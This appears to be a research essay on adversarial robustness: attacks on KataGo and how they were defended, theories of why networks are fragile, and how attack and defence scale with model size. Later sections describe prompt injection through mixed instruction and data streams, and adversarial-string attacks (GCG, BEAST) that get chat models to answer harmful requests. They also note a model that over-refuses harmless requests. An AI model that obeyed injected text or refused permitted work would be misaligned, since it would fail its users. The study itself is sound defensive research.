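The next standard is the cost of training a successful adversary. Let $C(a)$ be the computing needed to train an adversary $a$, and let $w(a,\pi)$ be its win rate against the program $\pi$. For a target win rate $q$, the program's robustness is

$$R_q(\pi)=\min_a\{\,C(a): w(a,\pi)\ge q\,\},$$

where the adversary may use no more computing per move than the program does. Every successful attack puts an upper limit on $R_q$. There is also a limit that requires no attack at all. A copy of the program would win half its games against the original, so $R_{0.5}$ cannot exceed the cost of training the program itself. Tseng and colleagues therefore report the adversary's training cost as a share of the victim's.

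Finally, a robust program should correct its mistakes when it has more time to search. Tseng and colleagues measure this by how quickly the program's win rate against the adversary rises with more visits. They compare this with its results against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program needs far more search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy, extra search is not correcting the error efficiently.

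### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's creator, David Wu, had already begun a defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other versions of the attack. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, the May 2023 network, even without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when KataGo had 100,000.

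By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary again, and it won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. They estimate that this KataGo network is superhuman with only 64 visits.

They also found a weakness in the December network unrelated to rings. Most Go rulesets include a superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. In the gift attack, the adversary has a group inside KataGo's territory that should be dead. KataGo adds a stone beside another of its own, for no benefit, which lets the adversary capture both. KataGo would normally recapture one stone, but superko forbids this because it would restore the board position from before KataGo added its stone. The adversary uses the extra turn to save its group.

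*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the gift was still harmless. A gift at move 344 revived an entire group, and another at move 366 turned the game in the adversary's favour. The adversary, trained with 6% as much computing as KataGo, won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits.

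Wu found that the network's outputs for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule, although its inputs include information about the rule. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where the gift does no harm. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises from those harmless cases. Search corrects this error more easily than the cyclic one because the damage appears within two or three moves, whereas in the cyclic case the decisive mistake can come long before the capture.

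In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older cyclic adversary against the May network. The retraining took 293 days of V100 time, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's whole training. The new adversary builds a larger and longer ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

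People could use these attacks too. Pelrine, who had performed the original attack by hand, studied the new game records and then played the December 2023 network without computer help. He won with the large-ring method on his third attempt against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The earlier cyclic method took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo was limited to one visit. With more visits, the attacker must make the area look valuable enough for KataGo to offer the gift but not so valuable that it searches there and finds the danger.

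Wu's defence was modest, since games that started from the attack positions made up less than 1% of KataGo's training. He also cared more about KataGo's general strength than its robustness, so these results do not show how well a more determined defender could do.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some playing strength. They started with the undefended 2022 network and trained it in rounds. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the network and trained the adversary to beat it.

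Using 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. The ninth and last victim also beat all the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of its games against this last victim when the victim used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. Training this adversary, including all the rounds it built on, took 26% as much computing as training the victim.

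That adversary had an unusual advantage because it had adapted to every earlier version of the defence, whereas an outside attacker would see only the finished program. To imitate an outside attacker, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and trained it directly against the last victim. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim.

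The new adversary had found another cyclic attack by itself. It leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture while KataGo builds a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them, and it is normally safe because the owner can answer any attempt to cut it. The adversary then threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo closes the gap, which fills an empty point the ring needs to avoid capture, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could prevent this by capturing one of the exposed stones, as a human player would.

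Here more search did protect the victim. At 4,096 visits the outside adversary won only 4% of games, and another, trained from the finished cyclic adversary, won 5%. Both had stopped improving, but the original adversary's late breakthrough showed that a plateau in training is poor evidence of safety. The ninth adversary's results show that the last victim has weaknesses at high visit counts, even if outsiders would struggle to find them.

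These outside adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the victim's 512 in the games they mostly won. Tseng and colleagues reduced the adversaries' search and found that the extra search helped but was not the main reason they won. With 64 visits, the two outside adversaries and the gift adversary won between 55% and 91% of their games, and with no search they still won between 13% and 29%.

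Training for robustness also made the program's average-case performance somewhat weaker. The last victim rated about 107 Elo points below the network it started from and lost about two-thirds of its games against that network, though it was still clearly superhuman. The loss may come from this way of training rather than from a built-in trade-off between strength and robustness in Go.

Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 V100-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. The defender therefore used far more compute to find attacks than to learn to stop them. A better-funded defender could run many more rounds, though nobody knows how many would be enough.

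### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

Wu had suspected that the defeated programs misjudged rings because they all used convolutional networks. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play, without using any of KataGo's games.

The transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network and needed more search to play well. The researchers estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and became superhuman at 65,536. *Vision transformer*, a page on the same website, describes three games the transformer played against professionals. It won two and lost the other after misplaying a complicated opening that had also troubled early versions of KataGo.

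The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having trained against one. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting and found this attack the easiest of the new ones to carry out.

The transformer also misjudged a smaller ring that Tseng and colleagues constructed on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, yet at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the unbroken ring correctly. If the problem were too few layers to follow a ring around a large board, the transformer should judge smaller rings correctly. Its error on the small board therefore makes lack of depth a less likely explanation, although Tseng and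 colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would be robust.

They also tested the transformer at different stages of its training. As it grew stronger at ordinary Go, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary, and so did a convolutional network they trained for comparison. One would expect the opposite if the weakness reflected general incompetence at Go. However, the adversary had learned to beat a strong program, so its methods may simply have been less suited to the way weak networks play.

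A different network design had more success against the original attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated transformer layers with convolutional ones. They trained this hybrid and a purely convolutional network on a million human games, then had both play the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained rings. The adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. The design of a network seems to affect how well it handles rings. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against the hybrid, and KataGo's defence had also looked good until an adversary was retrained against it.

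### Why new cyclic attacks keep working

Wu's explanation is that the cyclic weakness is a large family of weaknesses. A ring may be big or small, and may or may not enclose an empty point of its own. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The surrounding groups may have many liberties or few, and there may be a ring inside the ring. These features combine, so the number of situations grows exponentially.

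Ordinary fights between large groups are as varied as rings, but they come up often enough in self-play for the network to learn many of them. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. An adversary needs only one kind of ring that the network misjudges, and once it finds one, its training does little to push it toward others. Each attack exposes only one or two gaps, so later adversaries can exploit the rest.

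All nine adversaries in the alternating training used rings, but they varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People find these differences trivial, because in nearly every case a person could save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it in time. The victims had to learn many of the variations separately, which fits the pattern of quick repairs followed by new attacks.

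The failure to generalise is at least as important as the rarity of rings in training. In the nine-round defence, nearly a fifth of the victim's training games were against an adversary that specialised in rings, yet a new variation of the attack still defeated the victim. More varied examples might overcome this failure, since each adversary in that training tended to repeat one kind of attack.

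Training on a wider range of attacks seemed to give broader protection. The ninth adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 66% of games at 256 visits, despite never having trained against it. The adversary trained against the December network won only 5% of games against the last of the nine victims. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They suggest finding more efficient ways to generate attacks, or replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of strategies. A program could also keep learning while under attack, which the fixed victims in these experiments could not do.

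The weakness disappears on boards smaller than 11 by 11, where none of the adversaries won with its characteristic attack. Wu regards 8-by-8 Go as tentatively solved, because KataGo can work out most of the best opening lines. Premise 1 excludes cases like this as trivial, and they give little reason to hope for robustness in tasks too complex for near-perfect play.

### What the defences achieved

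The table compares the attacks using figures from Tseng and colleagues. The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the attack started from. Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the table lists the original attack at 10% of that compute instead of 14%.

| Program attacked | Its visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the program's |
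|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Large ring | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | Large ring | 56% | 9% |
| Last victim of nine rounds | 512 | Outside cyclic | 81% | 5% |
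| | 4,096 | Outside cyclic | 4% | 5% |
| | 4,096 | Ninth adversary | 59% | 26% |
| | 65,536 | Ninth adversary | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because its own training was short. Retraining the adversary against it took 409 V100-days, less than the 563 used to train the transformer, but training the original adversary had already taken 2,223.

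The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the research, notes that finding the new attacks took more computing power than beating an undefended KataGo. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 V100-days in total, about 1.7 times as many as the original adversary, and the ninth adversary took 3.3 times as many. Search also protects a defended KataGo better than it protected the undefended one. The original adversary won most of its games against the undefended KataGo at 10 million visits, while no adversary in the table won more than 56% of its games against a defended KataGo at 65,536 visits.

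KataGo's later networks were not clearly more robust than its earlier ones. At 4,096 visits, the best adversary trained against each successive network won 47%, 65% and then 75% of games. The adversaries differed in how much and what kind of training they had, so these results don't prove that KataGo was getting worse, but they don't suggest that its defence was nearly complete either.

None of the defended programs was human-robust, because an amateur could have avoided the fatal blunders. The programs also needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves. Every defended version of KataGo lost most of its games at some superhuman setting to an adversary trained with about a quarter as much compute, or less. This extends premise 2 to a superhuman system, at least for defences on this scale. The pass and gift attacks behaved like bugs that a developer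 could fix, but the cyclic weakness remained after each attempt to fix it.

In May 2024 KataGo's developers also began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues did not test them because their attack software would have needed extra work to run them. No test of these larger networks, or of any later KataGo network, appears to have been published. It is therefore unknown whether greater size and more training have fixed the remaining weaknesses. Finding out would require training a new adversary, since results against the old ones would not settle the question.

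## Explanations of the vulnerability and what they predict for stronger systems

Nobody can yet test a general superhuman system, so forecasts about one have to extrapolate from past failures. Such forecasts are more reliable when we know what caused the failures. Larger models should do better if current models fail because they are too small, but they may fail in the same way if the cause is what training rewards. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may contribute.

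### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features equals $\eta y$ plus random noise of standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

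Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time, but the noise mostly cancels in the average of all 10,000, which has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. To get high accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the weak features. Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and then their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time.

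A cleverer classifier cannot escape by checking the two kinds of feature against each other. Take an attacked input whose strong feature is right and whose weak features now point the wrong way. It looks just like an ordinary input from the opposite class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. To be highly accurate, the classifier must trust the weak features on the ordinary input, and so it gets the attacked one wrong. The ordinary case has probability $1-p$ and the attacked case has probability $p$. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with standard accuracy $1-\delta$ therefore has

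$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$, the limit on accuracy under attack is $19\delta$. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack. Using only the strong feature gives 95% accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs. More training data does not remove this trade-off, because it is a property of the task.

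Real image classifiers show a similar pattern. Defended models are less accurate on clean images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy when they used the full training sets, although it could improve it when training images were scarce. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites a comparison of 18 ImageNet networks in which the more accurate ones were more vulnerable.

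However, a trade-off seen in practice need not be inherent in the task. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) examines robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images and the robust model then trains on them too. The paper proves that this removes the trade-off entirely in one simple setting, linear regression without noise. People also seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

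Go is a clearer exception, because a Go program does not have to play worse to become robust. KataGo still lost to the cyclic attack, so a conflict between performance and robustness cannot be the whole explanation.

Where the conflict does exist, raising standard accuracy lowers the limit on robust accuracy. In the example above, an increase in standard accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lowers that limit from 19% to 1.9%. Better evidence raises the limit. If a second camera or another sensor raised $p$ to 0.999, a classifier could reach 99.9% on both standard and robust accuracy. The forecast therefore depends on whether a task offers enough evidence that an attacker cannot easily alter.

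### Patterns that people do not perceive

The weak features in that model are artificial. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for similar features in real photographs. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small change to the image can remove or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so it does not favor the shape of an ear over a faint pixel pattern that predicts the label equally well.

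Their main experiment tests whether such patterns carry real information:

1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and pick another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labels the photograph a cat.
3. Give the altered photograph the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set and train a new classifier on the result.
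5. Test the new classifier on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

A classifier trained on this set, whose labels look wrong to a person, scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10% and a normally trained classifier scored 95.3%. The corresponding scores on a simplified version of ImageNet were 87.9% and 96.6%. If the labels were simply mistakes, the classifier should have done no better than chance, so the tiny changes to the images must have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

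The altered images might also contain slight traces of visible cat-like features. To guard against this, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed rule that, for example, relabeled every dog as a cat. A classifier that learned from visible features would then label real dogs as cats and score very badly. The new classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10.

This account also explains why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned the most from them were also the most easily fooled by attacks made for the original classifier.

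The explanation from Ilyas and colleagues does not cover every attack. They acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Some adversarial inputs apparently exploit quirks of a single network.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also questioned how useful non-robust features are. They trained models on images containing only these features, using three methods that learn without labels, and measured how well a simple classifier could use what the models had learned. On CIFAR-10, the worst result was 31% of the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images. With images that kept only robust features, the worst result was 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

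But they had extracted these features from a classifier trained with labels. Models trained in other ways may have fragile shortcuts of their own, which would fit the researchers' finding that attacks rarely transfer between training methods. Changing the training method might therefore replace one set of weaknesses with another.

If this explanation is right, scale alone will not reduce the vulnerability. A more capable model can find more of the faint patterns that predict the answer, and ordinary training will still reward it for using them. Developers would have to penalise reliance on fragile patterns, as adversarial training does.

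### Too little data or too small a model

A more hopeful possibility is that robustness can be learned but takes more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one in a simple model of data, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. They found a similar gap on standard image datasets.

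Training a linear classifier on limited data leaves small errors in its weights. On ordinary inputs, these errors shift the score in different directions and mostly cancel, so the classifier is still accurate. But an attacker can change an input so that the errors all shift the score in the same direction. To withstand such an attack, the classifier needs more precise weights, which take more data to learn. How much more depends on the kind of data, according to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023).

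Model size may matter too. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied models that fit their training data almost exactly, including its random errors. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each with $d$ numbers, and the model has $P$ parameters. Ignoring constants, its Lipschitz constant $K$, the limit on how sharply its output can change, satisfies

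$$K\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}.$$

Fitting the data takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting it smoothly takes about $nd$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images ($n$) of 3,072 values each ($d$). A model with 50,000 parameters would have a $K$ of at least about 55, and lowering $K$ to about 1 would take some 150 million parameters. The same calculation for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images gives about 190 billion. These figures are rough, because the constants matter and real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

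The result also assumes isoperimetry, which roughly means that the data are spread out like high-dimensional random noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker limit without that assumption, $K\gtrsim\sqrt{n/P}$, under which a number of parameters proportional to $n$ might be enough. So theory does not settle whether a robust image classifier needs millions of parameters or hundreds of billions.

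Of the explanations, this one most supports the view that vulnerability fades with scale. The improvement in certified accuracy from billion-parameter networks is consistent with it. But Bubeck and Sellke's theorem only gives a minimum size, and a larger model can still be fragile if nothing in its training favours a smooth solution. This minimum also grows with the amount of training data and the size of each input, so a model that reads long documents or watches video might need many more parameters. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to large language models, because they usually do not fit their training text exactly.

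### How much of the input space a class fills

A recent geometric account gives less reason to expect that scale will help. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network was confident, and repeated this many times, then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied.

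In an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the region of images assigned to each class extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. If the network's "cat" region fills nearly the whole space of images, any photograph of a dog will be close to some image that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller class regions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust ones were far from the 10 to 20 directions of real photographs.

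Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions. At full image size, the region for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" covered about 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and the region for a string of random letters covered about as many. Training on such a large collection had evidently not taught the model to reject meaningless images.

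The measurement may describe the vulnerability more than it explains it. If a network is fragile, a tiny change makes it confidently classify almost any noise image as a cat, so the collected images remain nearly as varied as the noise they started from. Networks that resist small changes would then score lower almost automatically. The CLIP result is still evidence that a broader system can have the same problem.

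### Situations that training rarely covers

Training improves a model most on the situations that come up most often. The best example is KataGo's weakness with rings of stones, which seldom arise in self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and habits is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge.

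Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in the nine-round defence the program also generalised poorly from the rings it had encountered. Self-play cannot be a general cause either, since image classifiers are also vulnerable and do not use it.

The forecast depends on which of these problems improves. Suppose a kind of position has 20 features, each with two possible forms, which makes about a million combinations. If a program had to learn each combination separately, doubling its training would let it handle only one more feature. A system that grasped the general rule, as human Go players do, would need only a few examples. Greater capability would therefore help if it brought better generalisation, but much less if it came only from practising common situations. Developers can also change which situations are common in training, by using varied opponents or searching for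 failures.

### More features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how networks store information. Each layer represents its input as a list of numbers, and researchers often model each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 500 numbers can have only 500 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

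If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, then measuring feature $j$ gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

Interference with a feature is the sum of the contributions from other features that overlap with it. Suppose each of 1,000 features overlaps with a target feature by 0.03. An ordinary image that fully activates ten of them adds at most 0.3 to the measurement of the target. An attacker who activates all 1,000 at a strength of 0.05, each in the direction that raises the target, adds 1.5, which can make the network respond as if the target feature were present. The theory behind superposition does not rule this out. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) explains that proofs that such a layer computes reliably assume the active features are unrelated to how the network has arranged its directions, an assumption that fails when an attacker chooses the features based on that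 arrangement.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks where they could control the number of dimensions. When a network had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the training data left the arrangement of features to chance, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

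In larger image classifiers, the superposition explanation worked best under artificial conditions. Stevinson and colleagues limited the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier to two dimensions, and the overlaps between classes then predicted how attacks affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

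If superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found this in small networks and found indirect signs of it in ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier. But adversarial training might reduce superposition merely because it discards non-robust features, leaving the network with fewer features to store. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether changing superposition changes robustness in ResNet18, because nobody has a way to alter superposition in a real network.

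Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a conflicting result. On simple tasks with large networks, adversarial training made the networks more robust while increasing the number of features they represented. On harder tasks or with smaller networks, the number of features fell. This contradicts the simple claim that less superposition means more robustness, but superposition could still be one cause among several.

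Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is the main cause, making a network robust would mean giving up some of its capacity, because superposition lets it do the work of a much larger network. A larger network has more dimensions, but it would probably use them to represent more features. Training choices matter too. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions a network used and made attacks on it follow the overlaps between features more closely.

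### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models have two further problems that come from how developers build and use them. The first is prompt injection, which is possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page it reads as one sequence of text. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model has only learned a tendency to obey some parts and not others. An attacker can look for text that overrides that tendency.

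Older software had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and programs that pasted the text into their own commands ran the attackers' commands too. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data to the database separately. StruQ, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, attempts the same separation by training a model to follow instructions only in a reserved part of its input. It failed because the model had only learned to keep the two separate, and nothing enforced it. A developer can enforce a stricter separation outside the model, for instance by preventing an agent from sending messages after it has read an untrusted page. That protects the user even if the model is fooled, but it makes the agent less useful.

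The second problem concerns jailbreaks. Developers train a model both to help and to refuse, and some requests could warrant either response. A student and an attacker may send the same question about a virus, and no model can distinguish them from the text alone. This resembles the conflict in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. It may also help explain why GPT-6 Astra refuses more harmful requests than its predecessor but answers fewer harmless ones.

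A more capable model might get better at recognising disguised requests and planted instructions, but it could not recover information that the text does not contain. Developers can supply some of that information in other ways, for example by verifying who the user is. These problems therefore depend more on the design of the whole system than on the model's size.

### Telling the causes apart

Go separates the explanations most clearly, because Go systems can be vulnerable even though accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in the game. Self-play is not necessary for vulnerability either, since image classifiers are vulnerable and are trained without it.

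The evidence does not settle whether non-robust features or superposition better explains adversarial vulnerability, because both explain why attacks transfer and why adversarial training lowers accuracy. Superposition may also explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis propose that the tiny pixel changes activate overlapping combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. The two explanations could both be true if networks store many fragile features in overlapping directions. The Go experiments also cannot show how much of KataGo's weakness came from too few examples of rings and how much from poor generalisation.

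This uncertainty affects the forecast because only the shortage of data and parameters gives a direct reason to expect scale to help, and only if training favours robustness. The table gives the forecast for each explanation, assuming it is the main one.

| Cause | Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness conflict | Persists, and may worsen as accuracy rises | Whether the task offers evidence that attackers cannot cheaply alter |
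| Models use non-robust features | Persists under ordinary training | Whether training penalises fragile patterns |
| Too little data or too few parameters | Fades with scale | Whether the extra data and parameters go towards robustness |
| Classes fill too much of the input space | Persists under ordinary training | Whether models learn to reject meaningless inputs |
| Training rarely covers some situations | Depends on design | How varied the training is and how well the system generalises |
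| Many features share few dimensions | Probably persists | Whether developers give up capacity for robustness |
| Instructions and data share one stream | Depends on design | Whether something outside the model limits what injected text can do |
| Helpfulness competes with refusal | Persists for ambiguous requests | Whether the system knows who is asking and why |

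## How attack and defence scale with compute and model size

Premise 4 is that measurements of how attack and defence scale do not show the vulnerability ending before general superhuman systems exist. When Gleave called for such measurements in 2023, he described three possible results. If robustness improves more slowly than capability as systems grow, the gap between average-case and worst-case performance widens. If they improve at the same rate, the gap stays the same, and the balance between attackers and defenders probably does too. If robustness improves faster, the gap closes and scaling may eventually solve the problem.

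Whether more compute narrows the gap between a model's error rates on ordinary inputs and under attack can depend on how one measures the gap. Suppose ten times as much compute cuts the error rate on ordinary inputs from 10% to 5%, and the error rate under attack from 50% to 45%. The difference between the two rates stays at 40 percentage points, but their ratio rises from five to nine.

Defended image classifiers do not clearly fit the pessimistic case. Between the 2017 CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues and the current leading defended model, errors on clean images fell by a factor of 2.0 and errors under attack by a factor of 2.3. The best undefended models do much better on clean images, misclassifying only about 0.5% of them. But these comparisons mix the effects of greater scale and better methods. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers have to test many models that differ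 in little besides scale.

### Larger language models without a defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Gleave, did this for language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). They used two families of open models, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Pythia's developers trained ten models on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so the models differ in little but size. The versions that Howe and colleagues adapted to classify text have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is more modern and closer to commercial models, and they tested versions with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

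Six tasks required a choice between two answers: whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. On most of these, small models do nearly as well as large ones without an attack. The lowest spam accuracy was 98.0% for the smallest Pythia model and 99.0% for the largest, so a difference in robustness on that task cannot be due only to a difference in skill. A seventh task, used only with Qwen2.5, tested whether chat models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse.

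All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. RandomToken tries random strings until one works. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a white-box attack, uses the model's gradients at each step to pick promising changes to single tokens, then tests them and keeps the best. BEAST builds a string one token at a time without gradients, keeping the seven best candidates at each step.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about 50 times smaller, and size made no difference on the word length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness. They were consistently more robust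 when the task was to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already had safety training, which works better on larger models.

Spending more on the attack had a much more regular effect. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is the attacker's compute, Howe and colleagues describe the trend as

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a},$$

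where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, task and attack. The left side is the odds of success, so doubling the compute multiplies the odds by $2^a$. If $a$ were 1, an attack that worked 2% of the time would work 17% of the time with ten times the compute, and 67% of the time with a hundred times. A defence tested only against cheap attacks can therefore look much safer than it is.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

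Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist GCG. In each round they attacked the current model to make 200 new adversarial examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts, some clean and some attacked. They strengthened the attack over the rounds, from 8 steps to 64. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Adversarial training usually left accuracy on ordinary text unchanged or raised it.

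Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes so much more compute on a larger model that larger models still needed more compute overall. A large model that started out more robust than a small one kept its lead during training but did not extend it.

Larger models held up better when the attack changed slightly. Howe and colleagues trained models against adversarial strings at the end of the text, then tested them with the string 90% of the way through. On the spam task, larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start of the text, training did not reliably protect models of any size, though the researchers ran that test, which takes more compute, only once. This failure matters more than the success because a real attacker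 can choose where to put the string.

### The slope that favours attackers

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. Call these $C_A$ and $C_D$. If attack cost grows as a power of defence cost, then

$$C_A=k\,C_D^{\,s},$$

and on a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line of slope $s$. When the defender doubles its spending, the attacker has to multiply its own by $2^s$ to succeed as often as before. If $s$ is 1, both sides have to double. If $s$ is below 1, the attacker can keep up by spending less than twice as much, which favours offence. If $s$ is above 1, the defender has the advantage.

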